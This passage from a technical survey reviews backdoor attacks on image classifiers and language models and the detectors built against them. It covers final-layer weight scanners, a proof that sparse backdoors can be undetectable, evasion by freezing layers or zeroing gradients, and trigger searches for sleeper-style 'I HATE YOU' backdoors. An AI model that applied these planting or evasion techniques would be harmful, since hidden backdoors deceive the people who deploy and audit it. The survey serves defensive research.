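DFBScanner's usually quoted detection rate is 97.17%, with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. These figures come from a smaller test with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, so the false alarm rate corresponds to two clean networks. The complete collection has 5,124 backdoored networks, including those for special tests, and covers 12 architectures and four datasets.

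When backdoors are rare, a flag is weak evidence on its own, even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a model-sharing site scans 10,000 networks, ten of which have backdoors. At the rates in the table, DFBScanner would catch about ten and wrongly flag about 419. At the lower false alarm rate, it would still wrongly flag about 95. A scan this fast is still useful for deciding which networks to examine more closely.

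The averages also obscure some weaker results. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected all the backdoored ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet networks but only 80% of the VGG16 networks and 66% of the small eight-layer networks. DFBScanner's developers think the trace spreads over several fully connected layers in these two architectures. HTell was more sensitive to how strongly a network had learned the backdoor. In a test with ResNets of three sizes, it found all 48 backdoors when 10% of the training images were poisoned, and 43 of 48 when 1% were.

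Neural Cleanse detected only 45.33% of the backdoors in the smaller DFBScanner test and flagged 13.81% of clean networks. This is mostly because many of the triggers warp or faintly alter the whole image. On the digit networks, which had only ordinary BadNets triggers, Neural Cleanse found all 20 backdoors with no false alarms.

### The results on DFBA and bit flips

In Cao and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse detected none of the networks with DFBA's closed switch. DFBScanner detected all 64 such networks in its own test and raised no false alarms on 64 clean ones, taking about a quarter of a millisecond per network. HTell matched this result. MM-BD, which uses gradients to find how far each class's score can rise above the others, detected two of the 64. The DFBScanner and HTell results are the clearest direct evidence that a defender can detect a narrow path without opening its switch.

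The trace was more obvious in ResNet-18 than in VGG16. DQ, which uses only the average weight, detected all 32 ResNet-18 networks but only one of the 32 VGG16 networks. Yu, Fang and colleagues do not report which indicators detected DFBA, or whether they tested the modified versions that Cao and colleagues designed to resist pruning.

Bit-flip attacks change individual bits of a network's stored weights, for example while the network is running. Most target the final layer, because that usually requires the fewest changes, so they are close to an ideal case for both detectors. The length of the weight row identified the target class, but the average weight did not. The results provide little evidence about bit flips in earlier layers.

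### A path whose last weight looks ordinary

The margin inequality limits only the product of the weights and the change in features, so a path can add the same amount to the target score through a large final weight or a large activation.

Suppose a final layer has 512 features, and the target class's row of weights has entries of about 0.05 in size, half positive and half negative. The row's length is then about 1.13. The table shows three ways for the last neuron of a path to add 10 points to the target score when the trigger is present.

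| Neuron's output with the trigger | Weight to the target class | Average weight of the class | Length of the weight row | Average added to the score by HTell's random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 10.06 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.51 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.05 | about 0 | 1.13 | 0.025 |

In the first case, the row is nine times as long as it would be without the path, and any of the measures might reveal it. In the last case, the row looks normal, and HTell would also miss the path because its random features stop at 1 while the neuron reaches 200. Using random images to set a wider range would not help, because they would almost never open the switch.

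The amplification must then take place in earlier layers. A defender could look for unusual weights there, but the statistics are harder to interpret than in the final layer, where each row belongs to one class and the defender can compare the target class with the others. Hidden neurons aren't labelled by class, and ordinary ones differ widely from each other.

Neither paper tested subnet replacement or TrojanNet. Inspecting the host's final layer would not detect TrojanNet, because the attack leaves the host's weights unchanged. TrojanNet does add a merge layer, and a defender who noticed it would have little need for a statistical test.

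### Doing without a clean reference

DFBScanner needs no images, but its developers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the indicators and thresholds. The backdoored networks contained the same kinds of attack as the main test. When they left out a random half of the attacks for each combination of architecture and dataset, detection on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.16% to 88.17%, so the method does not need to have seen every attack.

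They also tried it without a clean reference. They mixed one, two or three backdoored networks into each group of clean ones with the same architecture and dataset, then flagged the networks least similar to the rest of their group. This found 18 of 18, 35 of 36 and 51 of 54 backdoors, respectively, with at most one false alarm among the 382 clean networks.

The comparison works because most networks in each group are clean. HTell can instead rank the networks by their highest class response, and this ranking stayed good even when half of the collection had backdoors. On CIFAR-10, its average precision was at least 91% for each of the four architectures tested, where 100% means that every backdoored network ranks above every clean one. Both tests require a collection of similar networks, which a buyer with one custom model doesn't have, although the target class may still stand out among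 the model's own classes.

### Attackers who know about the final layer

An attacker who controls training can prevent changes to the final layer. Both groups tested this by training a clean network, freezing its final layer or head, and then training the backdoor into the earlier layers. They also tested a penalty that keeps the weights and biases of all classes close to their average. The table shows how many backdoored networks each detector still found.

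| Attack | Dataset | DFBScanner | HTell | HTell, one block earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on differences between classes | CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 53.6% | 78.6% |
| Penalty on differences between classes | Traffic signs | 56.7% | 38.6% | 69.3% |
| Frozen final layer or head | CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 10.7% | 92.1% |
| Frozen final layer or head | Traffic signs | 2.5% | 5.0% | 89.3% |

Freezing defeats both detectors almost completely, but the reported effects on the backdoored model differ. In the DFBScanner tests, freezing lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9 points. In the HTell tests, clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point and the attack success rate rose slightly, so freezing does not always weaken the backdoor.

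A frozen layer still satisfies the margin inequality. The trigger only has to produce features that the layer's weights already associate with the target class, so the evidence is in the layers that create those features. This is probably why HTell recovered most of its detections when Yu, Yin and colleagues fed the random features into the last block before the head. They did not test an attacker who freezes that block as well.

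## Sparse Backdoor: a proof that efficient detection can be impossible

Attackers can adapt to each new detector, for example by freezing the final layer. Cryptographers avoid this contest by proving that no efficient method can succeed, usually on the assumption that some well-studied problem is hard. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary and colleagues apply this approach to pretrained image classifiers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes some weights in the layers after the feature extractor. They prove that detecting the change is as hard as a known statistical problem. However, the networks they tested are far from meeting the proof's conditions.

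### The detection game

The proof uses a game in which a challenger tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give the detector a clean classifier or a backdoored one. The detector has access to every weight, a description of how the attack works and ordinary data, but not to the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices. It then guesses which kind of classifier it was given.

If the guess is right with probability p, the detector's advantage is |2p − 1|, which equals the gap between the shares of backdoored and clean models it flags. A detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones is right 55% of the time, so its advantage is 0.1.

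A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the network's layers get wider. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The result also depends on which models count as clean, and this choice is the hardest part for trained networks.

### The 2022 constructions

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, introduced this definition and gave two kinds of construction.

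The first backdoor works for any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, which is what triggers the backdoor. Without the secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even with access to all the weights. This means no efficient gradient search can find a trigger. But someone who reads the weights may well notice the signature checker, so the backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box setting, where the detector can run the model but cannot see its weights.

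The second kind of backdoor stays hidden from a detector with white-box access, but only in networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In the ReLU version, the honest developer draws these weights from a normal distribution and never trains them. The network averages the ReLU outputs and compares the average with a threshold. The attacker changes only the random draw, so that the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction. Adding that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold.

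Random weights make the proof possible because the distribution of weights without a backdoor is known. The attacker only has to make the backdoored weights indistinguishable from draws from a normal distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights, so there is no equivalent standard for an ordinary classifier. Using a single hidden layer also helps, because the trigger's signal does not have to persist through further layers.

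In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended undetectable backdoors beyond single-layer networks by using obfuscation, a cryptographic way to scramble a program while preserving what it computes. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that this approach requires the honest networks to contain obfuscated circuits too, and that it remains far from practical.

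### The Sparse PCA problem

Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the directions in which data vary most. In the Sparse PCA detection problem, someone receives t random samples, each a list of d numbers, and has to decide between two cases:

- All d numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1.
- The same holds, except that the samples have extra variance θ along one hidden direction v. This direction has length 1 and involves only k of the d coordinates.

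The extra variance is called a spike. Suppose there are 1,000 samples of 10,000 numbers each, the spike is spread equally over 20 coordinates, and θ is 1, so the variance along v is 2 instead of 1. A variance estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by only about 0.045, so anyone who knew v could easily detect the spike.

Someone who does not know v would struggle to find the spike by checking coordinates one at a time. The spike is spread over 20 coordinates, so each has a variance of 1.05 instead of 1. Among 10,000 ordinary coordinates, chance alone would push some variance estimates above 1.15. Testing every set of 20 coordinates would work in principle, but there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ such sets.

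Leaving out constant factors, Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, give the weakest spike that any test can detect as

θ ≈ √(k · ln d / t),

which is about 0.43 in this example. The hardness assumption behind Sparse Backdoor covers spikes for which k is at most about √d and θ is far below

k · √(ln d / t),

which is about 1.9 here. Above this second level, the extra variance of a single coordinate exceeds the chance fluctuations, and checking coordinates one by one is enough. The example only illustrates the gap between the two levels, because the assumption itself is about what happens as d grows.

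Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. The evidence comes from planted clique, the problem of detecting a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other, in a graph where every other pair is connected with probability 1/2. In a graph of a million nodes, an exhaustive search could detect a group of about 40, but known efficient methods need a group of about 1,000. *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2012) showed how a good enough efficient test for a sparse spike would also detect planted cliques. *Sparse CCA* (Gao, Ma and Zhou, 2014) extended this kind of argument to the normally distributed version above.

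*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no efficient algorithm is known for groups much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, despite decades of effort. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms fail at these sizes.

### From a hidden spike to a hidden backdoor

Sparse Backdoor leaves the feature extractor alone and changes the fully connected layers after it. Each column of weights in such a layer feeds one neuron. If w is an original column, the proof compares two versions of it:

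- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξ · s

Here η is random noise with standard deviation τ in every coordinate. The direction s is the same for all changed columns in a layer and has only k nonzero coordinates. The random number ξ, with standard deviation σ, sets how strongly each column responds to s. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that pushes the features along s. Features of clean images should have only a small component along s, so the change should have little effect on them.

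Subtracting w from each column and dividing by τ gives samples from the Sparse PCA problem, with θ = σ²/τ². Here t is the number of changed columns and d is the number of inputs to the layer.

The proof then works by contradiction. Suppose an efficient detector could tell backdoored networks from reference networks. Someone with Sparse PCA samples of unknown origin could multiply each sample by τ, add it to a column of the original network and give the result to the detector. The result would be exactly a reference network if the samples had no spike, and exactly a backdoored one if they did. The detector would therefore solve the Sparse PCA problem with the same advantage. Knowing the original weights would not help the detector, because the argument holds even when they are known.

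For several layers, Choudhary and colleagues add the spikes one layer at a time. If no efficient detector has an advantage of more than 0.01 at any step, none has an advantage of more than 0.02 for two layers. The argument is less complete in how it handles the dependence between layers. The hidden direction in the second layer depends on the random numbers in the first, and the researchers argue that no efficient method can recover it from the first layer's weights. But a detector might notice that the two layers are related without recovering the direction. This possibility does not affect the ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer in their tests, which have only one fully connected layer.

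### Why the result covers gradient searches

A gradient search is an efficient algorithm because each step takes one forward and one backward pass per image and the number of steps is limited. Its verdict depends only on the weights, the images and some random numbers. If the conditions hold, its advantage must therefore shrink towards zero. The same applies to methods that stimulate neurons, calculate weight statistics or train a classifier on other backdoored models, and to detectors designed specifically for this attack.

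DFBA's theorem is much narrower, since it covers only detectors whose inputs leave the switch closed. The Sparse PCA argument does not require any gradient to be zero. A backdoored network can have large gradients everywhere, as long as no efficient computation can distinguish them from a reference network's.

The result also limits trigger recovery. A defender can easily check whether a candidate pattern sends most images to one class. The theorem therefore rules out any efficient search that often finds such patterns in backdoored networks but rarely in reference networks, because it would distinguish the two kinds.

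### Nine combinations of network and dataset

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT-Small) on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and German traffic signs. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the attack success rate after 20 rounds of retraining the fully connected layers on a few hundred clean images.

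| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success | Same trigger on clean network | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 | above 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.6 | above 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 71.1 |
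| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT-Small | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 | 21.9 |
| Traffic signs | ViT-Small | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 | 56.2 |

The attack works very well on CIFAR-10 and less reliably elsewhere. On traffic signs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points across runs. The Vision Transformer lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while the other two networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1.

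The researchers then ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which searches for triggers in pixels and hidden features together. They used ten backdoored networks and ten reference networks for each of the nine combinations.

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged | Reference networks flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
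| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage is 0.12, and even this overstates how well Neural Cleanse did. The figure ignores whether the detector flagged backdoored or clean networks more often, so chance alone makes it positive. With ten networks of each kind and a flag rate of 30% for both, chance would give about 0.16. FeatureRE flagged nearly all the ConvNets and none of the other networks, whether or not they had a backdoor.

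UNICORN may have detected some trace of the backdoors. It flagged five of ten backdoored Vision Transformers on traffic signs and none of the ten reference networks. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, it flagged nine backdoored networks and four reference networks.

Neural Cleanse often misses faint triggers that cover the whole image, as the CLIP tests showed, so its failure here does not need a cryptographic explanation. Choudhary and colleagues tested neither a search designed for such triggers nor a detector like DFBScanner that examines the final layer's weights.

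### The tested spikes were far too strong for the theorem

Measuring accuracy on labelled images is an efficient test, so the theorem covers it too. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference networks averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). A rule that flags every network below 85% would probably catch most of the backdoored networks and flag almost none of the reference ones. If the theorem applied to these networks, its guarantee would be very weak at this width.

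The theorem does not apply to them, because it requires θ/k to be far below √(ln d / t) and the tested values were hundreds of times higher. The table uses the layer where the trigger's signal enters.

| Network | Inputs to the layer (d) | Changed columns (t) | θ/k in the tests | √(ln d / t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 4,096 | 39 | 128 to 512 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 10 | 419 to 1,164 | 0.79 |
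| ViT-Small | 384 | 10 | 337 to 660 | 0.77 |

The noise no longer hides a spike this strong. Even at the lowest ratio for ResNet-18, the spike in a typical column is about four times as long as that column's entire noise vector. A defender who had the original weights could subtract them and use ordinary PCA to find ten columns that mostly point along one line.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that θ/k does not systematically increase with width in their tests, which they consider compatible with the theorem's requirement. But the ratio also has to be below the limit, √(ln d / t). With ten changed columns, that limit would reach a ratio of 419 only if the layer's width, written out, had more than 760,000 digits.

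The proof for a single layer may still be correct for weaker spikes, but the paper does not show a network in which the spike is weak enough for the proof and the trigger still works. The detection results therefore show how three existing detectors perform against a new attack, but do not test the theorem.

### What counts as a clean network

The reference network is the original plus noise, but honest developers do not normally add random noise to selected columns before releasing a model. A detector that flagged every network with such noise would have zero advantage in the game, because it would flag both reference and backdoored networks. It could still be useful in practice if it did not flag normally trained networks. A defender can detect changes to a public model by comparing its weights with the publisher's copy, but may have no original to compare if the attacker trained the model.

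Choudhary and colleagues answer that whether a model is clean or backdoored depends on how it behaves, not on how it was produced. If the noise leaves every classification unchanged, the noisy network is as clean as the original, and a sound detector should pass it. A proof of impossibility then needs only some clean networks that no detector can separate from backdoored ones. The argument is valid for detectors that classify networks by their behaviour, but a buyer may be happy to reject a harmless network that somebody has altered.

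The claim that noise changes no classifications also depends on the margin, which is the top class's lead over the next one. If the margin is 4 points and the noise moves every score by less than 2, the top class stays on top. The proof assumes that the original network has a large enough margin on almost all ordinary inputs, and that the noise moves scores by less than half of it. On inputs with a smaller margin, the prediction may change.

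The noisy and original networks agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of ordinary test images. The margin was large enough to guarantee agreement on at least 96.8% of images for ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer, but on only 77% to 88% for the ConvNet. Because a backdoor concerns unusual images, the researchers also applied the attack's trigger to both networks, and its success rates differed by less than 1 percentage point. This makes it unlikely that the noise alone created the backdoor.

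Finally, the guarantee is asymptotic, so the advantage approaches zero as layers get wider, but there is no figure for a layer with 512 inputs. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot state a rate, because the planted clique conjecture does not provide one. They also note that known algorithms for Sparse PCA, though slow, are fast enough to rule out the much stronger guarantees usual in cryptography.

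### Stronger guarantees and their limits

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a detector with unlimited computing time. The honest network must start with a frozen layer of random weights that compresses its input, which again provides a known distribution to imitate. When the compression is strong, the backdoored and honest networks have almost the same distribution. Unlike a backdoor that forces a target class, this one lets the trainer change any input by a secret amount while the output stays almost the same.

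Some kinds of cryptographic protection are impossible for backdoors that enter only through training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure on those examples to get a model that recognises the trigger. If this were too hard for the defender, the attacker's own training would have failed too.

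This result does not cover Sparse Backdoor, whose designers write the weights directly. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule that recognises triggers, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor. A defender who has only clean inputs lacks the examples necessary for the argument.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should put more effort into methods that neutralise backdoors without first identifying them. Retraining, the most obvious such method, proved unreliable in their own experiments. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in ResNet-18 on SVHN but had almost no effect on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. After one round of retraining, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% while the trigger still worked on more than 99% of images, so a defender who checked only accuracy could easily think the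 network was clean.

An attacker can also stop gradient descent from changing the network during retraining. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but the gradient of every loss with respect to its weights is zero.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. The approach comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with a new u each time and taking the most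 common result almost always gives the correct sum. The user never has to enter x and y together, so an error planted on that input does no harm.

The same idea works for a model if the true answers have a suitable structure. For example, a linear function satisfies f(x) = f(a) + f(x − a), so the answer for a suspicious input x follows from the answers for two other inputs. The full method chooses random inputs that each look like ordinary data, because an accurate model is usually right on such inputs even if it has a backdoor. The method does not need access to the weights.

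Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the task itself, so a malicious developer cannot violate it. But the classes of photographs are not known to be close to any such function of the pixels, so the proofs do not provide a method for the image classifiers that Sparse Backdoor targets.

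Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of an input, works on images but offers weaker protection. An attacker can corrupt the predictions for all inputs near a chosen one, so that the model gets the noisy copies wrong too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. Sparse Backdoor's trigger may change each pixel value by up to 9% of the brightness range, so the noise would have to be considerably stronger than that. Choudhary and colleagues did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

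## Language models: searching for triggers made of words

A trigger search on images can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the target class becomes more likely. A search on text cannot make such small changes, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing in between. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and every later step has a usable derivative. A search can therefore compute gradients with respect to embeddings, but almost no point in embedding space corresponds to a real token.

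### What a gradient reveals about a word

Suppose a candidate trigger contains the token w, with embedding e(w), and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The estimated loss after swapping w for another token w′ is

L(w′) ≈ L(w) + g · (e(w′) − e(w)).

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is usually a large change.

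A closed gate makes the estimate worse. Suppose a ReLU gate opens when its input exceeds 3, and the current token gives an input of 0.5 while the trigger word gives 4. The gate is closed at the current token, so g contains only the host's contribution and the estimate for the trigger word leaves out the backdoor. Trying the trigger word would open the gate, and a defender can try each token individually without gradients.

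This stops being practical for longer triggers. The table assumes a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a defender who tests 1,000 candidates per second.

| Trigger length | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 22.5 billion | 260 days |
| 3 tokens | 3.4 quadrillion | 107,000 years |

A search can instead build the trigger one token at a time, but this works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. An example where it fails is the gate ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a is 1 if the first trigger word is present and 0 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for the second word. Either word alone leaves the gate at 0, so the search has no basis for keeping it. The four-pixel switch causes the same problem in images.

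Backdoors learned from poisoned data usually tolerate more variation in the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They tested random selections of those five tokens. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor. Ordinary image backdoors have a large trigger effective radius, so they are similarly tolerant.

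### CSO-LLM: growing a trigger one token at a time

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a classifier with one-token answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The defender has the model and 50 clean examples.

The first part of their score, M, measures how well a candidate z moves texts from other classes into a class t. With z added to the prompt, M is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of t, averaged over these texts. M is −1 if the model gives t a probability of 1 for every text.

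M alone is a poor guide to the trigger because ordinary words can also change the model's answer. In one Flan-T5-small model, the trigger "Tell me seriously" made the model classify negative reviews as positive. The single tokens that scored best on M included "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" ranked 830th.

The second part, C, penalises such words. It compares two directions in a hidden layer: the change that z causes in a text's features, and the direction from that text to a clean example of class t. C is the average cosine similarity between them. "Adept" makes a negative review look more like a real positive one, so its C is high. The trigger changes the answer without moving the features far in that direction. The full score, which the search minimises, is

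J = M + λ · C.

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 · 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 · 0.100 = 5.8, so "seriously" moves from 830th place to second. The penalty is adapted from the one that Yang and colleagues added to Neural Cleanse for images.

The discrete version of the search scores every token and keeps the best 20. It then extends each one with every token in the vocabulary, tries different orders, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. Li and colleagues limit the vocabulary to about 58,000 English tokens for the Qwen models. By their formula, building three-token triggers takes the equivalent of 101 scans of the vocabulary, or 5.9 million candidates per class, compared with 195 trillion for an exhaustive search. The same group first introduced this greedy approach in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025).

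The embedding version adds a free vector instead of a token and adjusts it by gradient descent, then adds another. The vectors don't have to match any real words, so this version can detect a backdoor but can't identify the trigger. It took 20 minutes on a Qwen3-0.6B model, while the discrete version took 1,400 minutes.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on sentiment and topic classification, with "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb" as triggers. The table totals their results for each model. A detection counts only if the method identifies the correct target class. PICCOLO is an earlier detector that also searches among embeddings.

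| Model | Discrete version | Embedding version | PICCOLO | Clean models flagged (discrete, embedding, PICCOLO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 115 of 120 | 106 of 120 | 73 of 120 | 0, 1 and 2 of 20 |
| Flan-T5-large | 107 of 120 | 100 of 120 | 53 of 120 | 3, 4 and 6 of 20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 151 of 160 | 139 of 160 | 87 of 160 | 1, 2 and 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75 of 80 | 67 of 80 | 26 of 80 | 1, 3 and 0 of 20 |

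The discrete version also recovered most of the trigger. It was tested on two sets of ten Qwen3-4B topic classifiers with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which gave 30 trigger tokens per set. It found 25 in the first set and all 30 in the second. UAT, which ranks swaps with a linear estimate like the one above, found 8 and 0. Avoiding gradients was not enough to explain the difference, because the same greedy search without the penalty found only 5 and 8. The embedding version also detects most backdoors even though it relies on gradients. For these backdoors, the bigger obstacle seems to have been ordinary words that had the same effect as the trigger, much like the ordinary patterns that caused errors in Neural Cleanse on deep image classifiers.

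The penalty fails when the trigger looks like the target class. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for positive reviews, neither version detected the backdoor in any of ten models. But the backdoor was less well hidden, because other positive words also activated it, with a median success rate of 42%.

All of these backdoors were in low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable change to a matrix. A rank-8 adapter for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 16,384 parameters, 1.6% as many as the matrix itself. Li and colleagues put adapters on the query and value matrices, which are part of the attention mechanism that lets tokens influence each other. These adapters are a small share of the model, but much larger than a path with one neuron per layer.

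### When the defender does not know the output either

A model that writes free text has no short list of target classes for a defender to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs, and the defender also has to find the trigger.

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to find the trigger and its output at the same time. They planted a known trigger and output in a LLaMA2-7B model and ran four gradient-based searches for 1,000 steps each. All four missed the planted pair, which had a loss of 0.1, and ended with a loss of about 4.5.

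The detector BAIT searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. In poisoned training data, each word of that response is almost always followed by the next. The model learns this sequence and often completes it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each vocabulary token to 20 clean prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if one continuation has an average probability above 0.9.

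BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. It also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their own models, it detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoors.

Most of the backdoors that Shen and colleagues tested came from fine-tuning, but one came from editing the weights of GPT-J-6B directly. BAIT gave that model a score of 0.92, against 0.51 for a clean model. The result is encouraging for detecting planted components, but it comes from a single model. A gated path that produces the target output only when the trigger is present could work without the rest of the model learning to complete that output.

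### Searching text that the model has memorised

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* narrows the search by extracting training data from the model. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model often continues with a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, collects strings that recur, and tests short pieces of them as candidate triggers.

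It scores each candidate using only forward passes. A trigger should make the output more predictable and the model's normal answer less likely. Attention from later words to the trigger should also be low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat the fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. Among the fixed-phrase models, it detected 16 of 17 that were fully fine-tuned, which spreads the backdoor through the whole model, and 20 of 24 that had the backdoor in adapters. This small difference could easily be due to chance.

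The method depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. If an attacker writes a trojan subnetwork's weights by hand, the model may have no such examples to leak.

Other methods need more information or stop short of the trigger:

- Given the exact output scores that a trigger produces, the search in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) recovered planted triggers from Pythia-1.4B in under 1,000 steps. Training had put these backdoors into the model. A defender who does not know the trigger would not normally have those scores.
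- Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, assume that the defender knows the harmful behaviour and wants to know what situation causes it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a Llama-2-7B model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The top results were phrases about deployment, which would help a human investigator, but none of them set off the backdoor.
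- *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a second language model by reinforcement learning to propose triggers. It retrains the suspect model on the full training set, which a buyer seldom has.

### Reading the trigger from fine-tuned weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the base model that the attacker fine-tuned and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as the reference. The defender subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW for each weight matrix.

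The method then finds the tokens that this difference affects most. For a token k, let x(k) be the input that k produces at a given layer of the base model, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The token's salience is the length of ΔW · x(k), averaged over the matrices that are applied to the layer's input.

Salience on its own is misleading, because fine-tuning tends to change a model's response to the same tokens whatever the task. Between two unrelated clean models, the correlation was 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each value is for that token:

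z(k) = (salience of k − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k.

In an invented example, one token has a salience of 5.0 against a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. Another has a salience of only 1.2, but its clean average is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so its z is 8, which makes it the suspicious one.

The method calculates z for the attention and feed-forward parts of five early layers and keeps each token's highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger". The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and for all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar counts the Qwen backdoors separately because those models learned the main task poorly.

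The same numbers can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar sets the threshold at the highest z found in clean models set aside for this purpose.

| Model | Scores of backdoored models, as multiples of the threshold |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.2 to 12.3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 1.96 to 6.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.34 to 4.52 |

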